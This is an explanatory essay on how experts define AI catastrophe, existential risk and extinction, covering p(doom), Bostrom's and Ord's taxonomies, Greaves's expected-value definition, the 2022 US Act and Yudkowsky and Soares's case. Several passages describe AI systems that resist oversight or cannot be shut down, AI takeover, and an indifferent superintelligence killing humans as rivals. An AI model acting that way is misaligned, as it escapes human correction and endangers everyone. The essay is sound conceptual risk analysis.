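# What experts mean by catastrophe, existential risk and extinction from AI

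## What can "AI catastrophe" mean?

Researchers, company executives, philosophers and legislators have all warned that AI poses a catastrophic risk, a phrase with at least three common meanings. A legislator may mean an accident or attack that kills or injures more than 50 people, the figure in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude). Someone else may mean the death of every human being. A philosopher may mean that humanity permanently loses its chance of a good future, which could happen with most people still alive. Nick Bostrom calls that loss an existential catastrophe, a term that also covers extinction.

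Definitions of "AI catastrophe" range from 50 casualties to everyone now alive, a factor of about 160 million. The philosopher's definition concerns what humanity could still become and sets no number of deaths, so it can't be placed on that scale.

### Outcome, risk and probability

A catastrophe is an event, and a risk is the chance that it will happen. MichaelA (2020) makes this distinction in a footnote to *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. On MichaelA's reading, what Bostrom calls types of existential risk are types of existential catastrophe. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) similarly blur the two terms in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the standard collection on the subject, when they write that it is "not possible to recover from existential risks" but plainly mean the disasters themselves. The slip is harmless in that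 passage, but it matters more when one person calls AI an existential risk, meaning that the chance is above zero, and a listener takes this to mean that the disaster is likely.

The word "catastrophic" describes the size of a loss and leaves its likelihood open. Risk analysts often multiply the two, and Baum (2009), in a review of the book, gives the general definition of risk as probability times magnitude. By that definition, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10 million deaths is equal to a certainty of 10,000 deaths, because the expected toll of each is 10,000. But only the first is a global catastrophic risk, because the term covers risks of the highest magnitude "regardless of their probability", as Baum puts it.

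Bostrom and Cirkovic rate the severity of a risk by its scope (how many people it would affect), intensity (how badly) and probability. But they sort risks into kinds by scope and intensity alone, which is clearer than including probability.

They also count risks that exist only relative to what someone knows. In their example, an empty cave is unsafe for a person who cannot tell whether a lion lives in it. Similarly, if physicists are nearly but not quite certain that a particle collider cannot destroy the world, a small subjective risk remains. Someone who says that AI poses a risk may therefore be describing their own uncertainty as much as the AI itself.

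### Global catastrophic risk

Bostrom and Cirkovic say the term "global catastrophic risk" lacks a sharp definition. They use it loosely for a risk that might "inflict serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". Their candidates range from volcanic eruptions and pandemics to economic collapse and worldwide tyranny.

The editors use two examples to show how large a catastrophe must be. A disaster that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage, such as a major earthquake, is too small. One that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, such as an influenza pandemic, qualifies even if some region of the world escapes it. The editors deliberately left the thousandfold gap between these examples vague, since they saw no need for a precise cut-off at that stage. An AI disaster that killed a million people would fall into that gap. Baum reports the definition as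 roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion "or more", which turns the upper example into a threshold that the book itself does not set.

Ten million deaths is about one in 800 of the people alive today. Global catastrophes by that standard have happened many times, and humanity has survived all of them. The editors' partial list includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the Spanish flu, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

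In their scheme, scope ranges from personal to local to global to trans-generational (affecting everyone who could come to exist later). Intensity ranges from imperceptible to endurable to terminal, and "terminal" includes both death and a permanent, drastic fall in the quality of life. A global catastrophic risk has global or trans-generational scope and endurable or terminal intensity. The editors consider existential risks an especially severe subset of these.

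MichaelA disputes that existential catastrophes are a subset of global catastrophes. A society could slide into a permanently bad future with no sudden rise in deaths or economic damage, perhaps because most people share a deeply flawed ideology and like the result. This would be an existential catastrophe but, MichaelA argues, not a global catastrophe in the 2008 sense. The objection is strong if the test is the figures for deaths and dollars, but weaker if it is the definition's actual wording, which concerns well-being and clearly covers tyranny. The definition is hard to apply to a dystopia whose inhabitants approve of it, because whether their well-being has suffered depends on one's theory of well-being.

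MichaelA quotes an alternative to the 2008 definition, a working definition from the biosecurity specialist Jaime Yassif. Yassif applies the term to something that could permanently alter civilisation's course and undermine its long-term potential, or even threaten its survival. The Spanish flu is clearly a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition, but it probably does not meet Yassif's, because the world recovered.

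### Five features on which definitions differ

A definition of AI catastrophe can specify five things: what people lose, how much they lose, whether the loss is permanent, what must cause it, and by when it must happen.

A catastrophe may involve the loss of lives, health, money, well-being, control or future potential. Bostrom and Cirkovic also count losses to "other morally relevant beings" besides people. The news site Axios reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), an article on what AI researchers fear, that some of those who speak of doom mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. This loss of control is called disempowerment, and it can happen with or without mass death. There is no obvious way to convert one kind of loss into another. Both examples in Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 bands list deaths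 alongside dollars, at a ratio of one death to a million dollars, but the editors never present this as an exchange rate.

The harm threshold is the size of loss at which a definition of catastrophe starts to apply. It can be a number of casualties, a sum of money or a share of the population. A lower threshold includes smaller disasters, which may be much more likely than large ones, so the probability of "a catastrophe" can rise even though nobody's view of the future has changed.

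A catastrophe's permanence is separate from its size. A pandemic could kill a large part of humanity and leave survivors who rebuild, whereas a stable world dictatorship might take power with little bloodshed and never end. For Bostrom and Cirkovic, permanence also changes how people must manage a risk, because nobody can learn from a first existential disaster. Permanence is itself ambiguous. Arepo, commenting on MichaelA's post, distinguished between a collapse that makes recovery impossible and one after which humanity simply does not recover. The first category is narrower, and Arepo thought it much less probable.

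Most of the field's vocabulary concerns the cause of harm. Misuse means that people use an AI system to do harm, for instance to design a biological weapon. Loss of control means that nobody can reliably correct an AI system or shut it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review supported by more than 30 countries, covers malicious use in one chapter and loss of control in another, under malfunctions. A further chapter on systemic risks covers effects on jobs and human autonomy, which may occur without any misuse or malfunction.

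Definitions of loss of control differ on whether they include harm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) follows the safety report, and its definition covers systems that resist oversight, that nobody can reliably interrupt, or that recursively improve themselves. A system could meet that definition before anyone was harmed. Somani and colleagues, quoted in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), include "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences" in their definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* also argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption would be sufficient. If so, an AI takeover is only one form of loss of control.

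The distinction between misuse and loss of control matters to institutions, even though a virus is just as deadly whether a terrorist or a runaway system released it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues for analyzing the two separately, at a time when oversight bodies must divide limited resources among several risks. South Korea's AI Safety Institute has loss of control within its mandate, while the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation works mainly on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The categories can overlap, as when Axios describes a rogue AI that develops weapons for malicious people. Bostrom and Cirkovic sorted their own chapters into risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts, and put AI under unintended consequences. They conceded that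 the sorting was often fairly arbitrary. An earthquake, for example, is natural, but the toll depends on where people build.

A definition may also require the harm to come from a single incident. If the threshold is more than 50 deaths in one event, a hundred separate accidents that killed 40 people each would not meet it, even though 4,000 people would have died. The requirement also excludes slow changes that don't happen on a particular date, such as a gradual transfer of decisions from people to machines.

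Estimates of catastrophic risk also depend on the period they cover. In 2008 Bostrom and Cirkovic saw no significant global catastrophic risk from climate change over the next several decades, but a real concern over many decades or centuries. Only the period differed, since the hazard and the threshold for catastrophe were the same. If a disaster has a constant 1% chance of happening each year, its chance of happening within *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is just under 10% for a decade and about 63% for a century. Nobody has good grounds for thinking that the yearly risk from AI is constant, which makes an estimate with no period attached even harder to interpret.

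### p(doom)

Much of the public argument about AI catastrophe uses the slang term p(doom), which means a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to disaster. The *p* stands for probability, and the disaster is often left undefined. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains p(doom) as the probability of human extinction "or similarly disastrous outcomes".

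The term "p(doom)" began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among rationalists, an online community with a long interest in probability and AI, according to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*. The earliest known use is probably a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on the community's forum, LessWrong. Tyler, a sceptic, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that some of them wanted attention. His examples were the astronomer Martin Rees and the politician Al Gore, and by "doom" he meant the end of the world in general. The narrower use, for AI, became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to speak publicly about the dangers.

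In a 2024 LessWrong essay, *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King noted that many people still apply the term "p(doom)" to nuclear war and climate change. Among those who apply it to AI, he found several different meanings: the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that we die soon after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches humans across most mental work) or superintelligence, which far exceeds them. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman uses it to mean the chance that AI ever kills us.

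The versions that begin "if someone builds AGI" are conditional probabilities, which can be much higher than unconditional ones. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI this century at 40%, and the chance of disaster given AGI at 50%. If disaster can come only through AGI, its unconditional probability is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. The forecaster could truthfully report either 50% or 20% as a p(doom).

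None of these figures is based on a record of past cases. Hinton has told CNN that people who offer them are giving "their gut feeling". Bostrom and Cirkovic had already accepted that analysts must rely on analogy, plausibility and judgement for risks without good statistics, and they thought it a mistake to study only the risks that allow better methods. A guess can still be about something specific. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on making AI systems act as their makers intend, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported this alongside an estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's estimate, unlike Hubinger's, specifies neither an outcome nor a date. The same article gives Hinton's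 10% to 20% as his probability that AI causes human extinction, but Axios' other piece that day, which explains the slang, gives the same range simply as his p(doom).

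## What does "existential risk" cover besides extinction?

The term "existential risk" has covered outcomes other than extinction since it came into use. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called a risk existential if its bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Most of the disagreement is about the second half of this definition. Applying it requires a view of what humanity's potential is and how much of it can be lost before the loss is drastic.

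### Bostrom's two definitions

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives the definition that people now quote most often. An existential risk threatens either "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, if that life survives, "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

The word "premature", which was not in Bostrom's 2002 definition, excludes an extinction that comes after humanity has achieved a reasonably large part of what it could. Bostrom considers that outcome an existential success, and already did in 2002. "Desirable" is also new to the main definition, although he used it in 2002 to describe one category of disaster. It makes explicit that somebody has to judge which futures are good.

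Bostrom also changed his mind about which extinctions count. In 2002 he wrote that if it were really better not to exist, humanity's collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. By 2013 his definition no longer required extinction to be bad, and it covered every premature extinction, including any that some theory of value would consider fairly benign.

Both papers contain a grid of risks, much like the later scheme in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The 2002 version sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). The theft of a car is personal and endurable, a fatal crash is personal and terminal, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are the global, terminal ones. Bostrom's examples of terminal outcomes for one person include severe brain injury and a life sentence in prison. By analogy, humanity could survive an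 existential catastrophe but remain permanently impaired or confined. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be endurable in this scheme, because humanity could eventually recover.

The 2013 grid classifies risks by five levels of scope and three of severity. The widest scope, "pan-generational", covers all or almost all future generations, and the severity label "crushing" replaces "terminal". An existential risk must be both pan-generational and crushing, so a pandemic whose survivors rebuild does not qualify.

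Bostrom supports this emphasis on future generations with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent the rest of human history. He expected most people to disagree. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and a life lasts about a century, 10¹⁶ lives are still to come, or more than a million for each person now alive. A collapse or tyranny that lasted for those billion years could also destroy most of the value of that future, so Bostrom considers such outcomes comparable to extinction.

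### Four classes, with AI in each

Bostrom's 2013 paper defines four classes of existential catastrophe in terms of technological maturity, meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

*Human extinction* means that humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In Bostrom's 2002 AI example, someone asks a badly programmed superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

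In *permanent stagnation*, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation may collapse for good, collapse and recover repeatedly, or level off far below what is possible. Bostrom's example of levelling off is a stable world regime that blocks new technology, perhaps with surveillance so thorough that nobody can overthrow it. If AI carried out this surveillance, it would help cause an existential catastrophe without killing anyone.

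*Flawed realization* means that humanity reaches maturity but permanently achieves only a small part of the possible value. In Bostrom's main example, machines replace biological intelligence but lack consciousness, so the future is wealthy and capable but arguably has nobody in it to enjoy the wealth. In an example from 2002, a small group controls the first superintelligence and uses it to shape the world around its own idiosyncratic values. The class also includes futures that start well but are bound to decay, for instance through destructive competition among large numbers of machine intelligences.

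*Subsequent ruination* covers a mature civilisation that starts well but later loses its prospects. Bostrom thinks the main danger at that stage might be hostile aliens or, if humanity is living in a simulation, whoever runs it. He gives no AI example, but hostile machines built by an alien civilisation would fit. The class is there mostly for completeness, since people today can do little about it except make sure humanity reaches maturity in good shape.

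These classes replaced a set from 2002: bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (humanity survives but never becomes posthuman), shrieks (a posthuman world that achieves only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable) and whimpers (a gradual, irreversible loss of the things people value). Bostrom thought then that crunches were much less likely than bangs, but he gave shrieks a substantial probability. The three specific shrieks he listed were a takeover by an uploaded human mind that made itself superhuman, a takeover by a badly programmed superintelligence, and a repressive world government, which someone might establish by controlling the first superintelligence.

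### Ord's three kinds

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He sorts these catastrophes by the kind of world that remains: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilisation is intact but permanently stuck in a terrible form, with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia).

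Ord considers humanity's potential destroyed when the greater part of it is gone and very little remains, according to passages collected in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis. He leaves the exact threshold vague. He would also count an event that fixed civilisation at its present level, if its potential is far greater. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child: the child doesn't suffer at once, but the long-term outcome may be catastrophic. Of Ord's three kinds of existential catastrophe, such a future fits only dystopia, even though its inhabitants might live much as people do now.

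Some of Ord's dystopias are futures that people want. In one, humanity deliberately hands the world over to machines without realising that they cannot feel. When a disaster has delayed effects, Ord dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, which can come long before anyone suffers. The process can be slow or sudden.

### From extinction to expected value

None of these definitions states exactly what "potential" is. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a series of more exact definitions. The first is the extinction of the human species, which fails because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, and because its descendants might evolve into a different species without any disaster. Greaves revises this to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, but that is still too narrow. It omits a nuclear war whose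 survivors never get beyond subsistence, a permanent totalitarian regime, and climate change that permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

Greaves therefore uses extinction as a benchmark and looks for a definition that includes any event about as bad, or worse. The benchmark works only if premature extinction would be enormously bad, which she accepts is controversial. Some people think humans do so much harm to other species that early extinction would be an improvement. They might still regard a permanent tyranny as a catastrophe, but they would need a different benchmark.

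The next candidate definition is what Greaves calls *ex post*, meaning that it depends on what an event actually leads to. On this definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, where that value is whatever would be lost if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. If you help a stranger across the road, and this leads through a long chain of accidents to a world dictatorship a century later, your good deed would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this strange but not obviously harmful, since nobody could have predicted it and nobody should spend money on preventing it.

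The main alternative defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) proposed this definition because of problems with both extinction and Bostrom's wording. In one of the paper's examples, an inescapable totalitarian regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. A definition based on extinction places the catastrophe at the eruption, although most of the damage happened when the regime took power. Bostrom's definition gets this right but is hard to apply to a regime from which humanity has a slight chance of escape. If such a regime counts as an existential catastrophe and humanity then escapes, the loss was not permanent after all. But excluding it would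 leave out the kind of event that people should try to prevent.

### A dictatorship that may not last

Greaves has a similar case, in which a world dictatorship has advanced technology and only about a 1% chance of ever being overthrown. She also discusses an AI-assisted takeover that looks permanent but might not be. The difference between the two definitions is easier to see with numbers, which are illustrative except for Greaves's 1%. Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 if no takeover happens, 0 if humanity goes extinct at once, 5 under a permanent dictatorship, and about 100 if a dictatorship takes over but soon falls. Suppose also that the takeover comes as a complete surprise.

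The expected-value definition compares two losses:

fraction lost = (*E*₀ − *E*₁) ÷ (*E*₀ − *E*ₓ)

Here *E*₀ is the expected value before the event, *E*₁ is the expected value given the event, and *E*ₓ is the expected value given immediate, painless extinction. Greaves suggests 90% as the threshold for calling a catastrophe existential, but considers 50% reasonable too.

With a 1% chance of overthrow, the future after the takeover has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5, or 5.95. The takeover therefore removes 94% of the expected value and passes either threshold on the day it happens. A successful revolt later would not change this. Under the after-the-fact definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe only if no revolt ever succeeds, so on that day there is a 99% chance that it is one.

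With a weaker regime, the definitions disagree in the opposite direction. If the chance of overthrow is 60%, the expected value after the takeover is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 5, or 62. The takeover reduces the expected value by only 38%, so it does not qualify even at the 50% threshold. But if the dictators happen to rule forever, the takeover is an existential catastrophe by the after-the-fact definition.

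| Chance of overthrow | What happens | After-the-fact definition | Expected-value definition (50% threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | The regime lasts | Existential catastrophe (95% lost) | Existential catastrophe (94% lost) |
| 1% | The regime soon falls | Not one (almost nothing lost) | Existential catastrophe (94% lost) |
| 60% | The regime lasts | Existential catastrophe (95% lost) | Not one (38% lost) |
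| 60% | The regime soon falls | Not one (almost nothing lost) | Not one (38% lost) |

The choice of definition also affects forecasts. Someone who gives the weaker regime a 10% chance of taking over must also accept a 4% chance of a takeover that proves, in hindsight, to be an existential catastrophe, but no chance of a takeover that is one by the expected-value definition. A later event may still meet that definition. If a single event ends all hope of overthrow, expected value drops from 62 to 5, so that event is an existential catastrophe. If the hope fades slowly enough, there may never be a single event that removes half of the remaining expected value.

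If a regime takes over and humanity later loses its slight chance of escape, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count both events as existential catastrophes. With the numbers above, however, the second event reduces expected value by only 16%, from 5.95 to 5. It would count as a catastrophe only if life under the regime were worth almost nothing, less than about 1 on this scale. If humanity escapes instead, expected value rises from 5.95 to about 100. They call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, and one of their possible real-world examples is the origin of life.

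One drawback of the expected-value definition is that it may exclude a disaster that everyone had good reason to expect, because it measures an event against what the evidence already suggested. If the evidence made the 1% regime's takeover 95% likely, the expected value beforehand was only about 10.7. The takeover then reduces it by 44%, which is below both thresholds. Greaves raises the extreme version of this problem, a catastrophe that has already happened and that everyone knows about. One solution she offers is to judge an event by the probabilities from before it occurred or became inevitable.

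### Whose probabilities?

In another of Greaves's cases, AI makes a dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows. The public reasonably hopes for a revolt until it discovers the truth. If the expected value of the future depends on the public's evidence, that value may collapse when the public finds out, so the discovery looks like an existential catastrophe. Greaves would prefer to say that the discovery is evidence of a catastrophe that has already happened.

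She gets this result by considering what the discovery would cause instead of what it would indicate. Conditioning, the ordinary way to update on new evidence, makes a permanent regime much more probable. She instead uses counterfactual imaging, which means working out what would happen if the discovery occurred in each way the world might be. Finding out that the regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so the discovery doesn't reduce expected value.

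Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead use objective chances. The regime's chance of lasting can then be close to 100% from the start, whether or not anyone knows it. Greaves thinks this can work if the chances are based on ordinary large-scale descriptions of the world, as when John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. She slightly prefers probabilities based on evidence, because it is unclear which scientific or everyday theory should supply the objective chances.

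Greaves then considers three possible meanings of "potential", the word that Bostrom and Ord use. If it means the value of the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship would not reduce humanity's potential at all, because a 1% chance of overthrow keeps a wonderful future possible. The second meaning is the value to expect if humanity acts as well as it can, but permanent dictatorships are catastrophes largely because people don't act that way. The third is plain expected value, and Greaves concludes that it is less confusing to use that term directly.

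Her preferred definition is an event that causes the *permanent* loss of a large fraction of expected value. She adds "permanent" to exclude an unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them all and dies, after which everything returns to normal. The harm could be as great as extinction, but the case doesn't resemble the disasters people worry about in practice.

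The size of the fraction matters more in realistic cases. The research group Forethought studies how to improve the long-term future, and its *Better Futures* equates existential catastrophe with a near-total loss of value this century. An AI-enabled regime that permanently reduced the expected value of humanity's future by 60% would count as an existential catastrophe under Greaves's lower threshold but not under this definition. Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that reducing existential risk shouldn't be the sole priority even for people who care only about the long term, because some possible futures fall between extremely good and nearly worthless. One reader of their summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Against Maxipok*, replied that most of the changes with predictable long-term effects would leave less than 10% of the possible value, and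 would therefore already count as existential catastrophes. This dispute is partly about how good the likely futures are and partly about where the threshold lies.

### When AI replaces humanity

By most of the definitions above, the death of every human need not be an existential catastrophe if AI systems take over the Earth, live happily and spread to other planets. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and Greaves notes that Ord intends much the same. Their reason is that membership of a biological species is not what makes a future valuable. Greaves says that from an impartial point of view, which gives humans no extra weight for being human, replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe if the AI has intelligence and sentience, the two properties she thinks make humans special.

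The classification depends on whether the successors can feel anything. If they can't, the outcome is a flawed realization in Bostrom's classification and a dystopia in Ord's. It is an extinction by Greaves's improved definition, because she requires the surviving life to be sentient. Greaves adds that even AI without feelings might avert an existential catastrophe if it went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

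Bostrom's classification is inconsistent about a superintelligence that wipes out humankind. In 2002 he listed this as a "bang", which means the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life. But a superintelligence built on Earth is also Earth-originating and intelligent. In 2013 he defined intelligence as the capacity for language, science, technology and cumulative culture, which a machine could have without being conscious. If the machine survives, the death of every human is not necessarily "human extinction" in his technical sense, and would fit more naturally under "flawed realization".

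A person who hears that AI poses an existential risk will probably not guess that the term might exclude the death of everyone they know. The impartial view measures the value of the whole future, and eight billion deaths are a small part of that total. Many people would reject the view for that reason, though it doesn't imply that those deaths are acceptable.

### The objection from contested values

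In 2002, Bostrom pointed out that what counts as an existential disaster depends on what "desirable" means. If a desirable future is one that includes as many as possible of the people now alive, he wrote, then even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years later would be an existential disaster without advances in life extension or widespread cryonics, because almost all of them would be dead. He left open whether "desirable" should be defined that way.

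Critics think that the standard definitions of existential risk rest on unstated beliefs about what is valuable. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, warned that the field's approaches were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. In a revised version published as a book chapter, Cremer and Kemp (2024) trace the definitions to three beliefs. Transhumanism holds that there is value in humans becoming something more than human. Total utilitarianism holds that we should seek the largest possible sum of well-being, whoever has it. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future should decide some of today's choices. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, has made a similar criticism.

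Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism. Of 760 World Transhumanist Association members surveyed in 2007, 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp concede that unpopularity doesn't make a view wrong, but think it risky for a small and influential group to define a danger to everyone according to its own values.

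Cremer and Kemp's best example is a humanity that lives sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's scheme puts this in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, because humanity never reaches technological maturity. Bostrom considers his criteria for stagnation purely descriptive, but that makes the problem worse, because a society can then count as an existential catastrophe however good it is. Greaves's definition avoids this result for anyone who thinks such a society would achieve most of what matters. But Cremer and Kemp go too far when they say that Bostrom's typology treats anything short of the full exploitation of available matter as failure. Bostrom counts a future as flawed only if it achieves a small part of the possible value, and he calls a civilisation successful if it achieves a reasonably large part.

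*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's definition is too narrow because it excludes worldwide disasters that cause mass suffering but not extinction. The definition does exclude such disasters if they are temporary, but suffering that permanently crippled humanity would be terminal in Bostrom's sense, even if nobody died.

Bostrom's main reply to the charge of utilitarianism is that many other moral views also give reasons to prevent existential catastrophe. People may have a duty to pass on what earlier generations built, or may see humanity's future as a shared project, as the philosopher Robert Adams does. Cremer and Kemp answer that such reasons support concern about extinction but not strong longtermism. They seem right, and these reasons are weakest for preventing stagnation. Someone who wants to hand civilisation on to their grandchildren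 has an obvious reason to oppose extinction, but much less reason to mind if those grandchildren never colonise space.

Bostrom also argues that if people don't yet know what the best future would be, they should keep their options open and improve their ability to choose well. This is a stronger reply, because it gives even a critic of transhumanism a reason to avoid irreversible decisions. It is less persuasive to someone who is confident that a modest, stable society is good enough, or who thinks the search for more powerful technology is the greatest danger.

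Cotton-Barratt and Ord take a more neutral approach and let "value" refer to whatever people care about, so two people can accept their definition and still list different existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp would instead study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which futures are good. Greaves doubts that a purely descriptive definition would improve discussion, because people with different values would then agree on which events were existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they were. The only purely descriptive definitions she knows of are based on extinction, which leaves out a permanent dictatorship.

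## What does "human extinction" mean when it is meant literally?

Defining catastrophe as human extinction avoids the argument about which futures are good. It leaves the smaller problem of deciding how few people must remain, and for how long, before humanity counts as extinct.

### No survivors, or too few to recover

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines extinction in the strictest sense, as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. A disaster that killed eight billion people and left a few thousand alive would not count. If the only survivors were a handful of people unable to have children, humanity would be extinct only when the last of them died. The paper treats the loss of a viable population as a separate event, because whether it leads to extinction depends on further assumptions about biology and the technology the survivors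 still have.

Looser definitions count humanity as extinct once the remaining survivors are doomed, and some forecasting studies set the threshold at 5,000 survivors. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. So a forecaster might count 4,000 survivors as extinction, while Vermeer might see a chance of recovery. This difference of a few thousand people is small compared with the number who would have to die under either definition. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and reducing the population below 5,000 would require a death rate of about 99.99994%.

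A definition may also need a time limit, since humanity will die out eventually. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research counts an outcome as extinction only if every human in this universe is dead within 300 years of an AI takeover and because of it. He excludes cases in which people make an informed choice to die out or to turn themselves into something very inhuman.

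Many frightening scenarios stop well short of literal extinction. Axios lists, among other routes to doom, a cyberattack that cripples infrastructure and a concentration of power that brings down civilisation. Neither scenario explains how people who barely depend on that infrastructure would die. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a case for extinction must explain why rescue, adaptation and survival would fail everywhere, and that evidence of severe disruption doesn't explain this.

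### The 2022 Act

In U.S. law, "existential risk" refers only to extinction. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, defines it as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Global catastrophic risk covers "events or incidents consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" on a global scale. Both definitions are now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code.

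The Act's definition of existential risk leaves out a permanent dictatorship, which Bostrom's includes and which could only be a global catastrophe under the Act. But the Act's definition covers the replacement of humanity by thriving, conscious AI systems, which Bostrom's may exclude.

The statutory passage does not define "human extinction". A July draft in the U.S. House of Representatives (2022) used the phrase "the risk of human extinction". The final wording refers to an "outcome that would result in" extinction, which arguably covers a population that is still alive but certain to die out.

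The Act also has a combined term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", with a low threshold. A threat qualifies if it could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", even if nobody expects it to set back civilisation. The examples include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and "emerging technologies", which is broad enough to include AI.

RAND researchers wrote the assessment that the Act required (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which follows the Act in equating existential risk with human extinction. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of these researchers, later used the term more broadly on a panel that The Debrief covered. He said that humans might die, but that the existential risk of AI could also take the form of people who "no longer engage in meaningful human activity" and lose their connection to one another, an outcome that would not count as existential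 under the Act.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mean extinction literally. Their 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of AI much more capable than people.

Their claim is conditional. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares whether superhuman AI would kill us all, he said yes, provided that people build it with "anything remotely like modern methods" and anything like today's poor understanding of AI. He could hold this view and still think that governments will prevent anyone from building such an AI.

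Soares made the basic argument in an earlier essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*. It concerns an AI that is completely indifferent to people and can achieve more of whatever it wants with more resources. Such an AI could use the energy in living things. It could also surround the sun with energy collectors, which would freeze the Earth. Richer resources elsewhere wouldn't protect people, because the AI could take those as well.

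Soares gives another reason an AI might kill people, which applies even if it has no use for their bodies. People who have built one superintelligence might build a second, which could become a rival. Killing them would probably be easier than watching them forever. Trade wouldn't save them once the AI could turn the same matter into something more useful than a human trading partner. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car was invented. The remaining horses survive because some humans like having them around.

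The essay shows at most that an indifferent AI would kill everyone. Soares acknowledges that the wider claim also assumes that an AI built by present methods is unlikely to care about humans at all. He believes this because he thinks that making an AI care even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of alignment (making an AI's goals match what its makers intend).

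### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer's team at RAND tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. One convincing scenario would refute it. The researchers examined whether an AI could use nuclear war, disease or climate change to kill every human. They did not consider whether an AI would want to, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

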